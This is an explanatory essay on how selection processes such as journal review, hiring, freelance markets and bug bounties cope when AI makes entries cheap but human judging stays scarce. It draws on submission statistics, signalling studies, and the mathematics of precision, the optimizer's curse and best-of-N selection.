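# Selecting among cheap AI-generated submissions when judging is the scarce step

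## How selection works and what changes when entries cost almost nothing

A selection process picks a few submissions from many. Examples include scientific publishing, hiring, research grants, design competitions, and bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The details vary widely, but in each case entrants produce entries, judges score them, and the organizer accepts the ones that score best. AI systems that write papers, applications and code have greatly reduced the work of producing entries, but careful judging still takes hours from people who have little time to spare.

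An *entry* is anything submitted for selection, such as a paper, a job application, a bug report or a proof. The *entrant* is the person, team or AI system that submits it. A *judge* is the human or machine that scores it, and a *reviewer* is a human judge. The selector wants entries of high *quality*, for example a paper whose finding is true and matters, an applicant who can do the job, or a bug report whose flaw exists. A judge can't observe quality directly, so they spend some time on the entry and give it a score, which reflects both quality and *noise*, meaning anything unrelated to quality. Sources of noise include tiredness, a reviewer from the wrong specialism, and fluent prose that makes a weak idea seem stronger.

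The *base rate* is the share of good entries in the pool, and *precision* is the share of good entries among those the selector accepts. Random selection would give, on average, a precision equal to the base rate, so the gap between the two is a fair measure of what the judges have added. Precision leaves out the good entries that the selector turned away, so a process can have high precision and still reject most of the good entries in its pool. *Judging capacity* is the total number of hours of competent judgement available in a period. A journal that doubles its number of reviewers does not double its capacity if the new reviewers don't know the field.

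Producing entries, judging them and choosing wrongly burden different people. Entrants do the work of producing entries, and the selector, or volunteers the selector relies on, do the work of judging them. The harm from a wrong choice is spread more widely. A bad hire, for example, hurts both the employer and the better candidate who was rejected. AI has reduced the work of producing an entry, but judging one takes about as much work as before as long as humans do it. The total work of judging therefore grows with the number of entries, and a selector who doesn't have enough time must spend less on each entry and risks making more wrong choices. The effort of producing an entry had also limited the number of entries without anyone planning it, and had revealed something about the entrants who made that effort.

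### A running example

Suppose the judges have 1,000 hours in total. At first, 500 entries arrive and 100 of them are good, so the base rate is 20% and each entry gets two hours.

Then writing an entry takes almost no effort, and 2,500 arrive. They include the same 100 good entries, and the 2,000 additional entries are all weak. The base rate of good entries is now 4%, and each entry gets 24 minutes of judging.

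| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judging capacity | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Entries | 500 | 2,500 |
| Good entries | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 20% | 4% |
| Time per entry | 2 hours | 24 minutes |

This example is deliberately simplified. Real entries range from bad to good, no sensible judge gives each one equal time, and some of the added entries would surely be good, since AI also helps able people who lacked time or fluent English. But the example separates the drop in judging time per entry from the drop in the share of good entries, which are easy to confuse. A selector who found 5,000 hours could again give every entry two hours, but 24 out of 25 entries would still be weak.

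### How large the flood is

The clearest counts come from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, and volunteer moderators check submissions. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its September submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in 2026. The September 2026 papers also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1 arXiv began to limit how many papers one person may submit, but October submissions still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

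Much of this growth is very recent. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites 248,823 submissions for 2024 and 284,486 for 2025, a rise of 14%. The 2025 total averages about 23,700 a month, and September 2026 exceeded that by 70%. Season does not seem to explain the jump, since September 2024 was almost exactly an average month for its year.

Submissions to the large publishers grew faster than submissions to arXiv in 2025. According to Achim, they rose about 20% at Elsevier, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million, and more than 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year, though this is a loose comparison because it counts published papers, not submissions. Growth can be even faster at single journals. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production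 is cheap*, notes that submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two.

Books have followed the same pattern. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell (cited in Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*).

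The number of submissions doesn't show who wrote them or whether they are any good, as Josh Dahl, who manages the manuscript system ScholarOne, points out about his own figures in a 2026 post, *Is Growth Always Good News?* Journals on the system received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers in a quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. The faster growth at small journals could come from weak AI-assisted papers aimed at the least defended journals, or from honest growth in regions and fields where small journals are the accessible ones. Dahl says he cannot tell which matters more. Some of the gap is probably also a statistical artefact, because a journal that happened to have a poor quarter in 2025 would be counted as small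 and then recover. Desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers, grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while editorial decisions of all kinds grew by 43%. That suggests the share of good papers is falling, though overworked editors might also have become quicker to reject.

### What one journal found in its own files

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), published in the management journal *Organization Science*, takes a much closer look. The researchers, all editors at the journal, examined all 6,957 first submissions it received from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated), and used the two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline.

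Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they had risen by 20%. The earlier window includes ChatGPT's first year, so if AI was already adding papers by then, the 42% figure understates the change. The number of papers with little or no AI writing (a score below 15%) fell. The number in every higher band grew, and together these increases offset that decline and accounted for the entire rise in submissions. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing.

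A paper at this journal must pass a plagiarism check, a deputy editor, and a senior editor, in that order, before it reaches reviewers. The outcomes below are for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, grouped by AI score.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
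| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers that used AI lightly did no worse than papers that used none, and the 15–30% band's small advantage in invitations to revise could be due to chance. Papers above 30% did worse. The last column somewhat overstates this drop, because heavily AI-written papers are also the newest. Of the 144 papers in the top band that went out to reviewers, 46 (32%) had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were still awaiting a decision, compared with 6% in the lowest band. The desk-rejection figures are safer to rely on because those decisions come early in the process.

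Even among the most AI-heavy papers, editors thought three in ten were worth a reviewer's time. These results are less bleak than the running example, in which every added entry is weak.

Bad prose explains only part of the rejections. The AI-heavy abstracts were harder to read by the standard formulas, with longer words and more jargon. But with readability held fixed, a paper at the top of the AI scale was about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one at the bottom. The difference shrank to 19 points when Gartenberg and colleagues also controlled for whether a team was based entirely outside English-speaking countries. When they compared papers by the same author, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Weaker authors may rely on AI more, or editors may respond to who the author is. The editors say they cannot separate these explanations from an effect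 of AI itself. They add that the distinction matters little to the journal, which has to handle the papers either way.

*Organization Science* handled the submissions by recruiting more editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. In the running example's terms, the journal avoided the 24-minute problem by adding judges, at a time when many journals struggle to find reviewers at all. AI now does some of the judging too. More than 30% of the journal's reviews show some AI writing, and the AI-written ones focus more on theory and less on data than human reviews of the same papers.

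### How much of the growth is due to AI

The editors' breakdown by AI score gives less support than it seems to for their conclusion that AI accounts for nearly all of the 42% increase in papers. Detecting that AI helped write a paper doesn't show that the paper would not have existed otherwise. If AI had added no papers, the field had grown by 42% for other reasons, and half of all authors had begun using AI to tidy up their text, then 71 of every 142 papers would be human-written, where there had been 100 before. Human-written papers would have declined and AI-written ones would make up the entire increase, which is the pattern the editors observed.

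Better evidence comes from comparing authors' employers. Gartenberg and colleagues studied two groups of 48 business schools that had similar publication records before 2005, when a ranking based on a prestigious list of 24 journals appeared. One group then raised its output in those journals, and the other responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the more responsive schools grew more, by about one extra paper per school every ten months, and all of the extra growth was in papers with AI scores above 15%. So when papers take little effort to write, submissions seem to grow most at schools that respond to publication counts. The editors call their measure of incentives noisy, and the result weakens when they leave out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

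Studies that follow individual authors give better evidence of cause and effect. Kusumegi and colleagues, whose 2025 work Achim cites, estimated that scientists produced 24 to 89% more manuscripts after they started using language models, depending on the field and the researcher. The models may not have caused all of the increase, since people may adopt a writing tool just when they have a lot to write.

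Detector errors matter less for totals than for any single paper. In an independent test that the editors cite, Pangram flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts as AI-written. It can only detect AI writing, though, so a paper counts as human if an AI system did the analysis but the author typed the text. The abstract is also an imperfect proxy for the whole paper. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, the two usually agreed, but some papers with human-looking abstracts had heavily AI-written bodies. There is no comparable breakdown for arXiv. Boboris says that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase but doesn't estimate their share.

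AI has almost certainly added a large number of entries. The exact fraction that comes from AI is unknown, and a selector with a full inbox may not need to know it.

### More production, little more output

If judging is the scarce step, a surge in production should lead to a smaller increase in finished work. Software is a good place to test this because programmers leave a record of every stage. A developer writes lines of code, bundles them into a "commit" (a saved set of changes), proposes them to colleagues for review, and later packages the project as a release that others can use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following months.

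With all generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose about seventeenfold, commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

Their explanation is that each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. If code multiplies by a factor A while the human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at that stage multiplies by

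[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming code, and ρ reflects how well code can stand in for effort. Their estimates imply a ρ of −3, which is poor substitution. Take θ as one half, purely for illustration. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Nearly all the benefit arrives with the first doubling, and after that the human stage sets the limit.

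The release figure is the least certain. For agents that work alongside the developer, releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code and by roughly zero among users of OpenAI's Codex. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to work harder anyway. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found 23% more commits, far below the effect of the AI tools. Releases are also an imperfect measure of selection, since developers often judge their own work and some of the human effort goes into design and coordination. Still, one would expect gains to shrink from seventeenfold to 30% where people have to check the work before it is released.

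The pattern continues after release. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, strong in some stores and slight in others. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The researchers could not determine whether most of the added apps are poor (a falling base rate) or users have not had time to find the good ones (a shortage of judging).

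## What the effort of applying used to reveal

When entries took effort to produce, that effort helped selectors choose. Someone who wrote a letter for one particular job probably wanted that job and thought they had a fair chance. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals quality because it is harder for weaker entrants than for stronger ones. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory of these signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his example.

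Suppose an interview is worth 2 hours of work to any applicant, and a good letter takes a strong applicant 1 hour and a weak applicant 3, because the weak one has to work harder to find something convincing to write. If the employer interviews everyone who sends a good letter, a strong applicant gains the equivalent of 2 − 1 = 1 hour by writing, and a weak one would lose 1. Only strong applicants write, so the employer can identify them by whether they sent a good letter.

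Now suppose AI cuts both costs to 0.1. Every applicant gains 1.9 by writing, so everyone writes, and after reading a letter the employer still knows only the base rate. Economists call this outcome *pooling*. It doesn't correct itself. If one applicant in five is strong, the employer now has five letters for every interview and might as well choose at random. A one-in-five chance of an interview worth 2 is worth 0.4, which is still more than the 0.1 cost of writing, so everyone keeps writing.

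The signal fails when applying takes weak and strong applicants equal effort, because any demand that deters the weak ones then also deters the strong ones. A reduction in effort alone doesn't ruin it. If AI had divided both groups' effort by ten, to 0.1 and 0.3, the employer could separate the applicants again by asking for ten times as much writing, though somebody would have to read it all.

### Freelance proposals before and after language models

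The best evidence that applications worked this way comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Click records showed that before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying.

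To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific points counted double, but fell to zero if the text was nearly identical to another proposal from the same person, since pasting one letter into a hundred applications takes almost no effort for each. After rescaling, totals ran from 0 to 18.

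Before language models, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, a large amount when the average winning bid was $113. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because it reflected effort. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals freelancers spent longer on scored higher, even among proposals by the same person, and that freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

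In April 2023 the platform added a button that generates a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. By spring 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9. The value of an extra standard deviation in score had fallen to $14.85. Among the freelancers whom employers hired, a higher score no longer predicted a well-finished job, but time spent on the application still did. But employers could no longer infer that effort from the text, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

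Proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences between them no longer carried information. This form of pooling is harder for an employer to notice than a stack of identical letters, which may be why employers still paid something for tailoring when it no longer predicted results.

Language models may also have changed the jobs on offer and the quality of the work. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and then removed the written proposals. In the simulation, employers see only bids and characteristics such as country and reputation. They hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute for the proposals. Abler freelancers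 also tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose by price.

In the simulation, average wages fall by 5% and freelancers as a group lose 4% of their surplus. Employers gain very slightly, because lower wages more than offset the worse work. The simulation models a complete loss of the signal, which is more than the data show. It also infers ability from freelancers' effort and bids, so the figures depend on the signalling theory being right.

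### How employers reacted

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the number of distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access gave the most help to freelancers who had tailored their letters least.

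After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT, but the drop suggests that freelancers who still wrote their own also benefited less from doing so. The drop was 51% among employers who had recently hired on the platform and 29% among the rest. Employers also gave more weight to freelancers' work records.

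Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the main change is who gets the job. Employers can fill as many jobs as before, and see as many completed, while passing over better candidates. The study also covers only the first five months, when employers still had other signals to use.

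Employers may still be able to detect some effort in AI-written letters. Freelancers submitted more than three quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Freelancers probably spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may explain little of the difference.

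### Cover letters from graduates

Freelancers have reviews from past customers, but employers have little besides a CV and a letter by which to judge new graduates. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities each applied to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The students had an hour to write, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from each company graded the letters without knowing who had used it.

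Access to ChatGPT improved the applicants' letters by 0.22 standard deviations, though the result was only marginally significant. The gain was 0.32 near the bottom of the quality range and smaller towards the top, so the letters became harder to tell apart. Recruiters were not detectably more willing to offer interviews. ChatGPT mostly improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Grammatical errors fell by more than a third, but the words got longer and the text became harder to read.

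With 137 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which failed to write a convincing account of someone's motivation. Current models are far stronger and may be able to do this.

In a follow-up experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Telling them which letters had AI help made no difference on average, but it led them to rate the best unaided letters higher and made them more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. Without being told, recruiters did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted letters.

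### Polished prose in papers

Academic readers have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier estimate of authors' extra output, also tested whether that sign still works. The researchers ran a detector for LLM use on the abstracts of preprints from three large archives and scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked which had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

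More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. This check is useful because many of the preprints had had little time to reach a journal.

If AI had only made good and bad papers look alike, the link should have disappeared, not reversed. Complex prose may now be a sign that AI did most of the writing, and at *Organization Science*, too, the most heavily AI-written papers did worst. Reviewers may also have come to dislike the style. The data are correlational, so they can't separate these explanations. Either way, an editor who trusts dense, professional prose now favours the wrong papers among a growing share of submissions.

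### When the entry is a piece of work

A selector could ignore the letter and judge a sample of work instead, such as a coding test. But this can fail too, once AI can do enough of the task. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which an entrant's expected score is

ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here *a* is creative effort, such as finding a new approach, and it benefits entrants with greater ability θ more. Mechanistic effort, *b*, is routine work such as writing standard code or trying many settings. It benefits all entrants equally, and more capable AI (a higher γ) increases that benefit.

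While γ is low, entrants need creative effort to do well. Such effort is easier for able entrants, so they score higher and Spence's condition holds. As γ rises, routine work becomes the easier way to gain points and entrants shift towards it. Past a threshold they make no creative effort, so expected scores no longer depend on ability and the contest pools able and less able entrants together. The threshold is higher for tests that reward creative work heavily, so these can still reveal ability when AI is more capable.

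The threshold is a mathematical result that nobody has tested. Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, but these predate ChatGPT and so cover only the case of weak AI. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. Stronger contestants used considerably more creative techniques than weaker ones, used about as many mechanistic techniques, and scored roughly 4% higher. This fits the mathematical model's prediction for weak AI.

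The model also assumes that AI helps only with the routine part. Qiu and colleagues support this partly with 2023 studies of AI systems much weaker than today's. The more creative work AI can do, the less a selector gains by redesigning the test around creativity.

### When help with writing improves selection

Effort in writing sometimes indicates a quality the selector wants, but often it doesn't. A programmer may write poor English and excellent code, and an employer who rejects them for their grammar is judging them on something unrelated to their programming ability.

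In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) tested whether writing errors in a CV are a useful warning about ability. Their experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, gave a random group of jobseekers on an online labour platform a tool that suggested corrections to their CVs. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. If the errors had been a useful warning, employers should have been less happy with the people they hired from this group. The study found no sign of that in star ratings, the tone of reviews or the probability of rehiring.

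The contrast with the Dutch students makes sense. The platform's jobseekers had more noise to remove. Their error rate without the tool was 8.0%, against 2.8% among the students without ChatGPT, and only a fifth of the jobseekers came from English-speaking countries. Their tool also corrected what they had written but didn't write anything for them.

Suppose an able programmer's CV deserves an 8 for content but gets a 4 because of bad English, while a weaker rival who writes well gets a 5. Correcting the English raises the programmer's score to 8, which puts the better candidate first. A tool that writes the whole application might raise both scores to 9, which would hide the difference between the candidates.

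Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, worked out when a boost from AI makes it easier to recognize expertise. In their model, the score of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, a boost from AI that varies between people, and noise. Everyone ends up choosing the same effort, so that part cancels out. Let *k* be the extra boost that comes with each additional unit of expertise, σᵤ² the variance of the part of the boost unrelated to expertise, and σₑ² the variance of the existing noise. Rearranged, their condition for AI to make evaluators more accurate is

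(1 + k)² > 1 + σᵤ²/σₑ²

The left side measures how strongly the score now responds to expertise, and the right side how much the noise has grown. If AI gives everyone exactly the same boost, both sides equal 1 and nothing changes, because evaluators can subtract it. If weaker writers gain more, *k* is negative and accuracy falls. (In theory it could rise again if experts ended up with the lowest scores, but Cowgill and colleagues think that unlikely.)

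AI can reduce accuracy even when experts gain more from it, because skill at using it also varies for reasons unrelated to expertise. If that variation is as large as the existing noise, evaluators benefit only when *k* exceeds 0.41. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, similarly find that application materials lose their value for hiring as applicants differ more in their ability to polish them. A grammar checker can also help by reducing the existing noise, which the formula holds fixed.

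Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea in 2023. They had 343 people write pitches for jobs or start-ups, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. The participants wrote first without help and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. These judges knew which pitches had AI help, and their errors were 4 to 9% larger for those pitches. Non-experts gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Participants always wrote the AI version second, so part of the effect could come from having a second attempt.

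Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, experts gained more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew the English terms of their field, so they could guide ChatGPT better than newcomers with equally limited English. Newer models need less guidance, which has probably reduced that advantage.

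## The arithmetic of choosing from a larger pool

As selectors learn less from letters and polish, they depend more on judges' scores. The value of a good score depends on the pool as well as the judge.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of good entries and 10% of bad ones. The first pool in the running example has 100 good entries and 400 bad ones, so the judge passes 80 good and 40 bad, and precision is 80/120, or 67%. The second pool has the same 100 good entries and 2,400 bad ones. At the same pass rates, the judge passes 80 good and 240 bad, and precision falls to 25%.

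That assumes the judge still spends two hours on each entry. With only 24 minutes, the judge will make more mistakes. If they pass 70% of good entries and 20% of bad ones, 70 good and 480 bad get through, and precision is about 13%. At the same pass rates, precision in the first pool would have been 47%, so in this example the change in the pool lowers precision more than the loss of time does.

In general, let π be the base rate, T the share of good entries that the judge passes, and F the share of bad entries that the judge passes. Then

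precision = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

This is easier to calculate with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an entry is good by T/F, which is 8 for the careful judge. In the first pool, odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1. In the second, odds of 1 to 24 become 1 to 3. To get back to 2 to 1, the judge would need a T/F of 48, which means passing fewer than 1.7% of bad entries while still passing 80% of good ones. When good entries are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how seldom the judge passes bad ones, since passing every good entry would raise it only from 25% to 29%.

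Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, turn the formula upside down to count the work left for experts. If a filter passes some entries on to experts, the number they must read for each good one they find is

1 + (1 − π)F / (πT)

A careful judge passes 1.5 entries for every good one in the first pool and 4 in the second, while a hasty judge passes 7.9. For mathematical proofs, Nie and colleagues built a filter in which one AI model looks for possible errors and another checks whether each is real and serious. At the same low rate of rejecting valid proofs, it sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than a filter that takes a vote among AI judges, and 57% fewer after further training. Cutting the bad entries that pass by 46% would raise precision in the second pool from 25% to 38%.

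### Why more candidates can still help

Precision treats quality as yes-or-no, but a contest with one winner depends on how good the best entry is, which gives a larger pool an advantage. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 random entries is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. The gains shrink because the expected maximum of n entries grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this standard result to study AI systems that pick among their own answers.

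If the noise in judges' scores has variance s² and simply adds to quality, scores have variance 1 + s², and on average only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high score is due to quality. The rest is luck. The entry with the top score therefore has an expected quality of

E[max of n] / √(1 + s²)

where E[max of n] is the 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24 above. If the noise stays the same, a larger pool always gives a better winner. But when judging capacity is fixed, more entries mean less time for each and so more noise.

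Suppose the judges split 100 hours equally among n entries, and an hour spent on one entry leaves noise with a variance of 1, equal to the variance in quality. If judging time works like repeated independent readings, halving the time doubles the noise variance. Each entry gets 100/n hours, so the noise variance is s² = n/100.

| Entries judged | Time for each | Noise variance | Average score of winner | Average quality of winner |
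|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 2 hours | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 10 | 10.75 | 0.98 |

If 1,000 entries arrive, the judges do better by carefully judging 100 chosen at random than by skimming all 1,000 for six minutes each. Judging only 50 is slightly better still. This is hard on the people whose entries go unread, and the judges will usually miss the best entry, but they would seldom have found it by skimming either.

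As judging time shrinks, the best number of submissions to judge falls, but not below five. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) studied decisions under a fixed total sampling time and found that when capacity is small, the best policy is to sample exactly five options. The formula above gives the same number. When noise dominates, the winner's expected quality is proportional to E[max of n]/√n, which is largest at n = 5.

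The advice to ignore most of the pool holds only if good entries are not too rare. If 4% of entries are good, a random 100 will include at least one good entry 98% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is good, the chance is under 10%. The table is also based on equal time for every entry. A quick first look followed by a careful second one would often work better than either option.

The better approach also depends on how many good entries the selector wants. In the running example's second pool, the judges could spend two hours on each of 500 entries chosen at random from the 2,500. They would pass about 16 good entries and 48 bad ones. If they hurried through all 2,500, they would pass 70 good and 480 bad. An employer with 64 vacancies would get about 16 good hires from the careful approach, and about 8 by drawing 64 names at random from the 550 that passed the hurried one. A software company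 that needs to fix every real security flaw would miss 84 of the 100 with the careful approach and 30 with the hurried one, so the hurried approach might be better for the company, despite the false alarms.

### The optimizer's curse

The table's last two columns diverge. When the judges skim 1,000 entries, the winner on average scores 10.75 but deserves 0.98. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Even if a judge's errors average out to zero over all entries, choosing the highest score favours entries the judge happened to overrate, so the winner tends to fall short of its score.

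In a simple example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error. With 30 options, that average rises to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, so the curse is worst in a pool of similar entries. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when three options' true values are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.)

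Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each score with what the selector already knew about the pool. In the model above, this means multiplying each score by 1/(1 + s²). If the judges spent equal time on every entry, the correction lowers the selector's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. With unequal time, the ranking can change. An entry that scores 2.4 after an hour of judging has an expected quality of 1.2, while one that scores 6 after six minutes has an expected quality of only 0.55, so the selector should take the first. The correction requires an estimate of the noise, which the selector could get by having several judges score the same entries independently.

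### When a few errors are enormous

If judging errors are normally distributed, very large mistakes are almost impossible. Suppose instead that a judge misreads one entry in 1,000 so badly that it gets the highest score, whatever its quality. With 100 entries, there is about a 10% chance that such a mistake decides the winner. With 1,000 entries the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is a near certainty. When this happens, the winner is on average no better than an entry picked at random.

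Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for errors that are independent of quality. If the distribution of errors has a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, and quality has a lighter one, then raising the required score eventually stops helping. The expected quality of the entries that meet it returns to the average of the whole pool, because a very high score is most likely the result of one extreme error, which could have happened to any entry. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the required score, because a very high score most likely belongs to a good entry that also had some luck.

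*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases in between, when quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner keeps getting better as the pool grows. With Laplace errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, the improvement levels off. With even heavier tails, the winner's quality peaks at some pool size and then declines towards the average. Even with normal errors, a large enough pool can produce a winner worse than a random pick if judges are least reliable on the worst entries, because the most extreme scores then go to bad work.

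Yano and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which good entries score higher on average but the scores of bad ones vary more. Averages matter most in a small pool and spread matters most in a large one, so selection first improves and then deteriorates. If μ stands for the average score and σ for the standard deviation of each group, the top bad entry catches up with the top good one at roughly

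n = exp[(μ_good − μ_bad)² / 2(σ_bad − σ_good)²]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for good entries and 1.4 for bad ones, this happens at around 23 entries. If the standard deviation for bad entries is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 3,000. The estimate is rough and ignores the base rate, but it shows why a selection process could work for years and then fail after the pool grows.

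Such errors seem uncommon in the AI judges studied, at least in small pools. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models (AI systems trained to score answers) and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scored eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. A flaw that affects the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the pool reaches about 1,000 entries. These studies did not test human judges, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

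### AI systems that pick among their own answers

AI systems can also produce many answers to a question and use a checker, such as a set of software tests or another model, to choose which one to return. Researchers often know the correct answers, so they can measure how well selection works as the pool grows.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that an imperfect checker limits the gain from making more attempts. They had language models write short programs, used each problem's standard tests as the checker, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests to find out which programs were correct. More attempts made it more likely that some program would pass, but didn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, with any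 number of tries. When returning a faulty program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The cap is the checker's precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a system that makes N attempts at a problem and returns one of the accepted answers at random:

chance of a correct answer = precision × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

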